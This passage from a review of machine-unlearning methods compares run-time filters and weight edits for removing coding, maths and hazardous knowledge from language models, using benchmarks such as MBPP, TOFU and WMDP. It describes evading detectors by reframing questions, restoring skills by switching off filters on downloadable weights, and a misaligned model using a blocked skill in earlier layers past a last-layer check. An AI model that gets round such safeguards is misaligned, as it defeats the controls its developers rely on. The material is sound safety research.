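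Long answers are more likely to be blocked by mistake because the method checks every token. If an answer that doesn't use the unlearned skill has an independent 0.1% chance of entering the box at each step, the method would block 0.1% of one-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure for long answers could be much lower. The small losses on the retained maths and coding skills, which require longer answers than MMLU, suggest that false alarms were uncommon there. These results provide little evidence about essays, translations or long conversations.

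### Choosing the box and finding the data

Li and colleagues found no efficient automatic way to choose $\alpha$. A box that is too small misses queries that use the unwanted skill, and one that is too large blocks queries that don't. They found the range of 15 to 20 only by checking where the code questions fell, and only for one model and one pair of datasets. So although drawing the box requires no retain set, a user still needs examples of other tasks to set its size.

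Li and colleagues also warn that a skill's queries may form a non-convex cluster, such as a crescent, which a box fits poorly. A box large enough to hold the whole crescent also covers the space inside its curve, where unrelated queries might lie. The researchers say the method could therefore degrade unknown abilities, which significantly qualifies the guarantee.

A box can fit badly even when the cluster has a simple shape. If two neurons always rise and fall together on the forget set, the queries lie along a diagonal line, but the box also includes the corners where one neuron is high and the other low. The method requires all the neurons to be in range at once, but it calculates each range separately and never measures how the neurons vary together, although Li and colleagues say it accounts for correlations among them.

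A tilted shape could follow the diagonal more closely. To draw one, a user must estimate how every pair of neurons varies together, and a layer with 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs. MBPP has only 374 training problems, so a direct estimate would be very unreliable. A practical version would need to simplify the key space first. The plain box avoids this problem because it needs only two numbers per neuron.

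Closely dependent skills are hard to separate with any version of the method. For example, if a model is meant to forget school maths but still solve physics problems, both skills may produce similar key vectors when the model is calculating. Li and colleagues suggest that spatial relationships among neurons could help tell such skills apart.

Finally, the user needs a dataset that represents the skill. This is easy to find for Python and school maths, but *Reveal and Release* points out that examples of unwanted behaviour can be private, rare or legally restricted. Public examples may also include irrelevant material or miss part of what the model knows. The study therefore searched for prompts that made the model itself produce relevant and varied examples. In tests on toxic language, coding and recognising names in text, unlearning with these examples worked about as well as with outside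 data, or better. The same approach could supply queries for drawing a box, but it still needs a reliable way to score whether each example belongs to the unwanted skill.

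## Whether the skill is removed or only withheld, and what that means for safety

Li and colleagues make only modest claims about safety. They hope their findings about key space will help research on "interpretability, safety, and control". They also suggest that private data, or inputs designed to make a model misbehave, may occupy smaller regions of key space that a later method could find.

Li, Sun and Weng did not try to remove hazardous knowledge, test their methods against people trying to get a skill back, or measure how quickly a model relearns one. Ordinary benchmark questions are not written to avoid detection, so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods would perform against determined users.

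Li and colleagues also describe Key Space Detection as "effectively erasing the learned skills", which overstates what it does. Both of their methods leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can restore the full skill by running the model without either method. This is a limitation for the Llama and Gemma models they tested, because Meta and Google let people download the weights.

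### What counts as unlearning

In *Position*, Sangyeon Yoon, Yeachan Jun and Albert No give the retraining standard a precise form. Let $\Theta_R$ be the model retrained without the data to be forgotten, and $\Theta'$ the model after unlearning. Training involves chance, so each has a probability distribution, written $\mathcal{L}$. Approximate unlearning requires that

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

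Dist is the distance between the models, which can be measured in their weights or their behaviour, and $\tau$ is the largest distance the developer will accept. Yoon, Jun and No call run-time methods "external filters" because the learned information stays in the weights. The label fits Key Space Detection well, but Neuron Adjust is less external because it changes the computation that produces the answer.

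They give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's maths solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. A filter could stop the model from repeating those solutions, but the model might still be better at other maths problems because it was trained on them. A model retrained without the solutions would lose that advantage.

Retraining can also leave much of a skill in place, as in the earlier example of the deleted Python programs. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model after filtering out about 97% of the text on the programming language Rust. Of the Rust functions it wrote when asked, 18% compiled (could be translated into runnable code), compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

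A developer who wants to block a dangerous skill may therefore want a lower score than retraining would give. *Position* treats this as a legitimate goal of policy rather than of unlearning. It also accepts qualified names as a compromise if researchers say exactly what they guarantee. On those terms, "skill unlearning" is a reasonable name only if it means that the model performs poorly on a skill, not that the skill is gone.

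### When withholding is enough

Many companies let people use a model over the internet but keep its weights private. Users then see only what the company's system returns, so a reliable block may be enough. *Position* also calls withholding "often sufficient" when the goal is only to control outputs.

A run-time block is also easy to reverse, so a provider could switch off the box for a vetted security researcher without maintaining a second model. Turani and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, but they recommend it only for models whose weights stay with the provider. They also warn that the provider must protect the data the method stores, because those data derive from the forgotten material.

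Withholding works only if the detector recognises the request. When Turani and colleagues framed questions about the forgotten authors to get around their detector, the share it caught fell from 86% to 74%. Missing a quarter of requests might be tolerable for school maths, but not for help with a weapon. *Position* reports that researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that models seemed to have forgotten.

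Private data poses a further problem, because blocking it can reveal that something is being hidden. Turani and colleagues ran five tests designed to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Before unlearning, the tests identified the texts to be forgotten almost perfectly. Their unlearning method only roughly halved this signal, partly because it made the forgotten texts score as less familiar than texts outside the training data. A fixed refusal message could similarly reveal the block if it appeared only for questions about one person.

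Withholding a skill is also a weaker safeguard than removing it against a model whose goals differ from its user's, one of the dangers that motivated Selective Pruning. Key Space Detection checks only the last layer, so a model could still use the skill in earlier layers while writing something that does not resemble the forget set.

### Refusing compared with changing the computation

Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, steers a model by turning its activations away from a direction associated with the forgotten topic. They also used the same detector to compare how much a model forgets with GUARD-IT and with the refusal instruction mentioned earlier.

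They measured forgetting with a score called Mem, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model has forgotten more. It combines four measures of what remains:

- extraction strength (ES), which is higher when the model needs less of the correct answer to complete the rest
- exact memorisation (EM), the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly
- the probability $P$ that the model gives to a paraphrase of the answer
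- the truth ratio (TR), which compares that probability with the probability of a wrong answer

Mem is the harmonic mean of one minus each measure:

$$\mathrm{Mem} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{ES}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{EM}}+\frac{1}{1-P}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{TR}}}$$

Mem stays low if even one measure shows a strong trace of the answer. If three of the terms $1-\mathrm{ES}$, $1-\mathrm{EM}$, $1-P$ and $1-\mathrm{TR}$ are 0.9 and the fourth is 0.1, Mem is 0.3, although the ordinary average of the four terms is 0.7.

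The table shows the results when the models had to forget 1% of TOFU's invented authors:

| Model | Before unlearning | Refusal instruction | GUARD-IT | Retrained without those authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The refusal instruction scored badly because it barely changed the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. GUARD-IT changed the calculation that produces that probability and scored close to the retrained models.

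The instruction may also have been a poor way to make the models refuse. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Turani and colleagues report an overlap of 0.80 with the correct answers, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The overlap before unlearning was 0.86 to 0.90. This measure normally uses the text a model writes, and a real refusal would share few words with the answer, so the model probably answered many questions despite the instruction.

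Key Space Detection does not depend on the model following instructions, because it discards the model's answer and returns a fixed message. Its result on a test like this would depend on whether the tester measured the returned message, which would contain nothing of the forgotten answer, or the probabilities inside the model, which would be unchanged. Neuron Adjust changes those probabilities, but Li and colleagues did not measure by how much.

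Turani and colleagues also tested statistically whether each model behaved like a retrained one on the forgotten questions. Under TOFU's criterion, the two are indistinguishable if the p-value is above 0.05. For the 1-billion-parameter model, GUARD-IT reached 0.77 and the refusal instruction 0.003. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, GUARD-IT's value fell to 0.0014. Part of its success on the smaller set may therefore be because that set has few questions, which makes differences harder to detect. Even so, a run-time method can evidently behave fairly similarly to a retrained model while the forgotten data stays in the weights.

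### Hazardous knowledge

The usual test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. WMDP was released with a weight-editing method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model so that hazardous text pushes its activations in a random direction, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before.

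On the cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU reduced it to 28.2%. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.1% with GUARD-IT and to 57.5% with RMU, so GUARD-IT, which works at run time, did slightly better on both measures.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues developed another run-time method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025). Like Key Space Detection, it checks for the unwanted content before acting. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons.

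To set up the method, Muhamed and colleagues select features that are much more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. For each query $x$, they then calculate

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with at least one selected feature active}}{\text{number of tokens in } x}$$

They compare $\rho(x)$ with a threshold, usually the value that 95% of ordinary passages fall below. A query in which 12 of 40 tokens activate a selected feature has a $\rho$ of 0.3, so the method acts if the threshold is below 0.3. It then sets all the selected features to a large negative value at every token, which disrupts the model's use of the related knowledge.

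Dynamic SAE Guardrails offers a practical way to choose the size of the box, which Li and colleagues left unresolved. Its user can decide what share of ordinary text may trigger the method, about 5% in this case, and calculate the threshold from that. The same approach could set $\alpha$ in Key Space Detection, although a false alarm there leaves the user with no answer.

The main test used Gemma-2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. It included only biosecurity questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options, so the original accuracy was 100% on the 522 of 1,273 questions that remained. Dynamic SAE Guardrails reduced it to 29.64%, compared with 50.00% for RMU. Both methods kept about 99% of the accuracy on MMLU questions that had passed the same filter.

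The MMLU result offers limited reassurance because each test omitted the harmless subject closest to the hazardous one, where unwanted damage was most likely. The biosecurity experiment used questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but none from the biology exams. In the cybersecurity experiment, Muhamed and colleagues added biology and left out computer science. A biology student needs a filter that distinguishes a question about how viruses replicate from one about making them more dangerous.

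Muhamed and colleagues also tried selecting features without any hazardous text. They searched existing feature descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 most relevant features. This still outperformed RMU, which is promising for cases where examples are too sensitive to share. But searching for a whole subject is imprecise, which makes the missing biology test more important.

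### Editing the weights

*Reveal and Release* took up the maths-and-coding test from Li and colleagues but edited the weights. Its researchers first train a small add-on module on examples of the unwanted skill. The module records how the weights would change if the model became better at that skill, and subtracting it moves the weights the other way. They then train a second module on the skill to keep and add it to repair the damage. With $\Phi_0$ as the original weights, one full round gives

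$$\Phi = \Phi_0 - \mu_0 \Delta_{\text{forget}}^{(0)} + \lambda_1 \Delta_{\text{retain}}^{(1)} - \mu_1 \Delta_{\text{forget}}^{(1)}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change recorded by one module, and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ control how strongly it is applied. The researchers chose these strengths by trial and error, aiming for each subtraction to remove at least 90% of the remaining skill and each repair to restore at least 95% of the score on the skill to keep.

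They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with RMU:

| Test | Original model | *Reveal and Release* | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 0.693 | 0.003 | 0.206 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 0.566 | 0.000 | 0.159 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.746 |

*Reveal and Release* removed almost all the measured coding skill but also lowered maths performance by 12.5% in relative terms. RMU didn't reduce maths performance, but it left about 30% of the original MBPP coding score. Neither method fully separated the two skills, which fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that maths and coding share neurons.

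The researchers did not run Neuron Adjust or Key Space Detection, so we cannot tell from the figures which approach is better. They also repaired the model with GSM8K's training questions and reported no test of general knowledge for this experiment, so the model might have lost other abilities that the repair did not cover.

If a company plans to publish the weights, editing the model has a clear advantage over a run-time method, because someone who downloads the edited model cannot restore its coding skill just by switching off a filter. But the weights may still contain the skill even if the model scores near zero.

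### How easily a skill comes back

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned a skill can still relearn it quickly. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Experiments with arithmetic gave the same result.

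This is a problem for the version of the definition in *Position* that compares only behaviour, because a model could match the retrained one on every available test and still hold most of what it needs to regain the skill. *Position* therefore also recommends checking whether further training restores the skill more easily than it would in a retrained model.

Lee and colleagues found that a new model did not have this hidden advantage. When they trained a randomly initialised model to copy one that had undergone unlearning, the copy picked up the wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted one. This takes a lot of computation, so they also tried partly scrambling the old weights before copying. On the small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. On WMDP,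 it slowed relearning but reduced MMLU scores by about 5% on average.

All the models they copied had edited weights. A model running Neuron Adjust could perhaps be copied too, since a new model trained on its outputs would never receive the old weights. The new model would then lack the skill rather than have it filtered, but only if Neuron Adjust had suppressed the skill thoroughly enough.

Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never been taught how to respond to check with models that had learned this skill and then lost it. Starting from the same level of performance, the models that had never been taught needed 5 to 20 times as much training text to reach the target. The factor was 4 to 11 for a rule in written chemical formulas, but only 0.8 to 2.7 for a point of English grammar, where the removal methods had not fully suppressed the skill.

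Their removal methods included withdrawing the relevant training signal after the model had learned the skill, training the model to make correct answers less likely, and misdirecting its activations as RMU does. All of these change the weights, so the factors do not apply to Neuron Adjust or Key Space Detection, which work at run time. Someone who has the weights of a model protected only by a run-time method can recover the skill without retraining.

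Relearning does matter for run-time methods if a provider keeps the weights but lets customers train their own versions of the model. Muhamed and colleagues tested this by further training models on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The RMU-edited model quickly regained its accuracy. Applying Dynamic SAE Guardrails to an unedited model slowed the recovery but did not stop it. With the guardrails applied to the RMU-edited model, accuracy stayed near 25% throughout the test.

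A provider could combine weight editing with Key Space Detection in the same way. Li and colleagues say their methods can be reapplied after each model update. But further training may move the key vectors out of the old box, so the provider would probably have to measure the forget set again and draw a new box for each customer's version.
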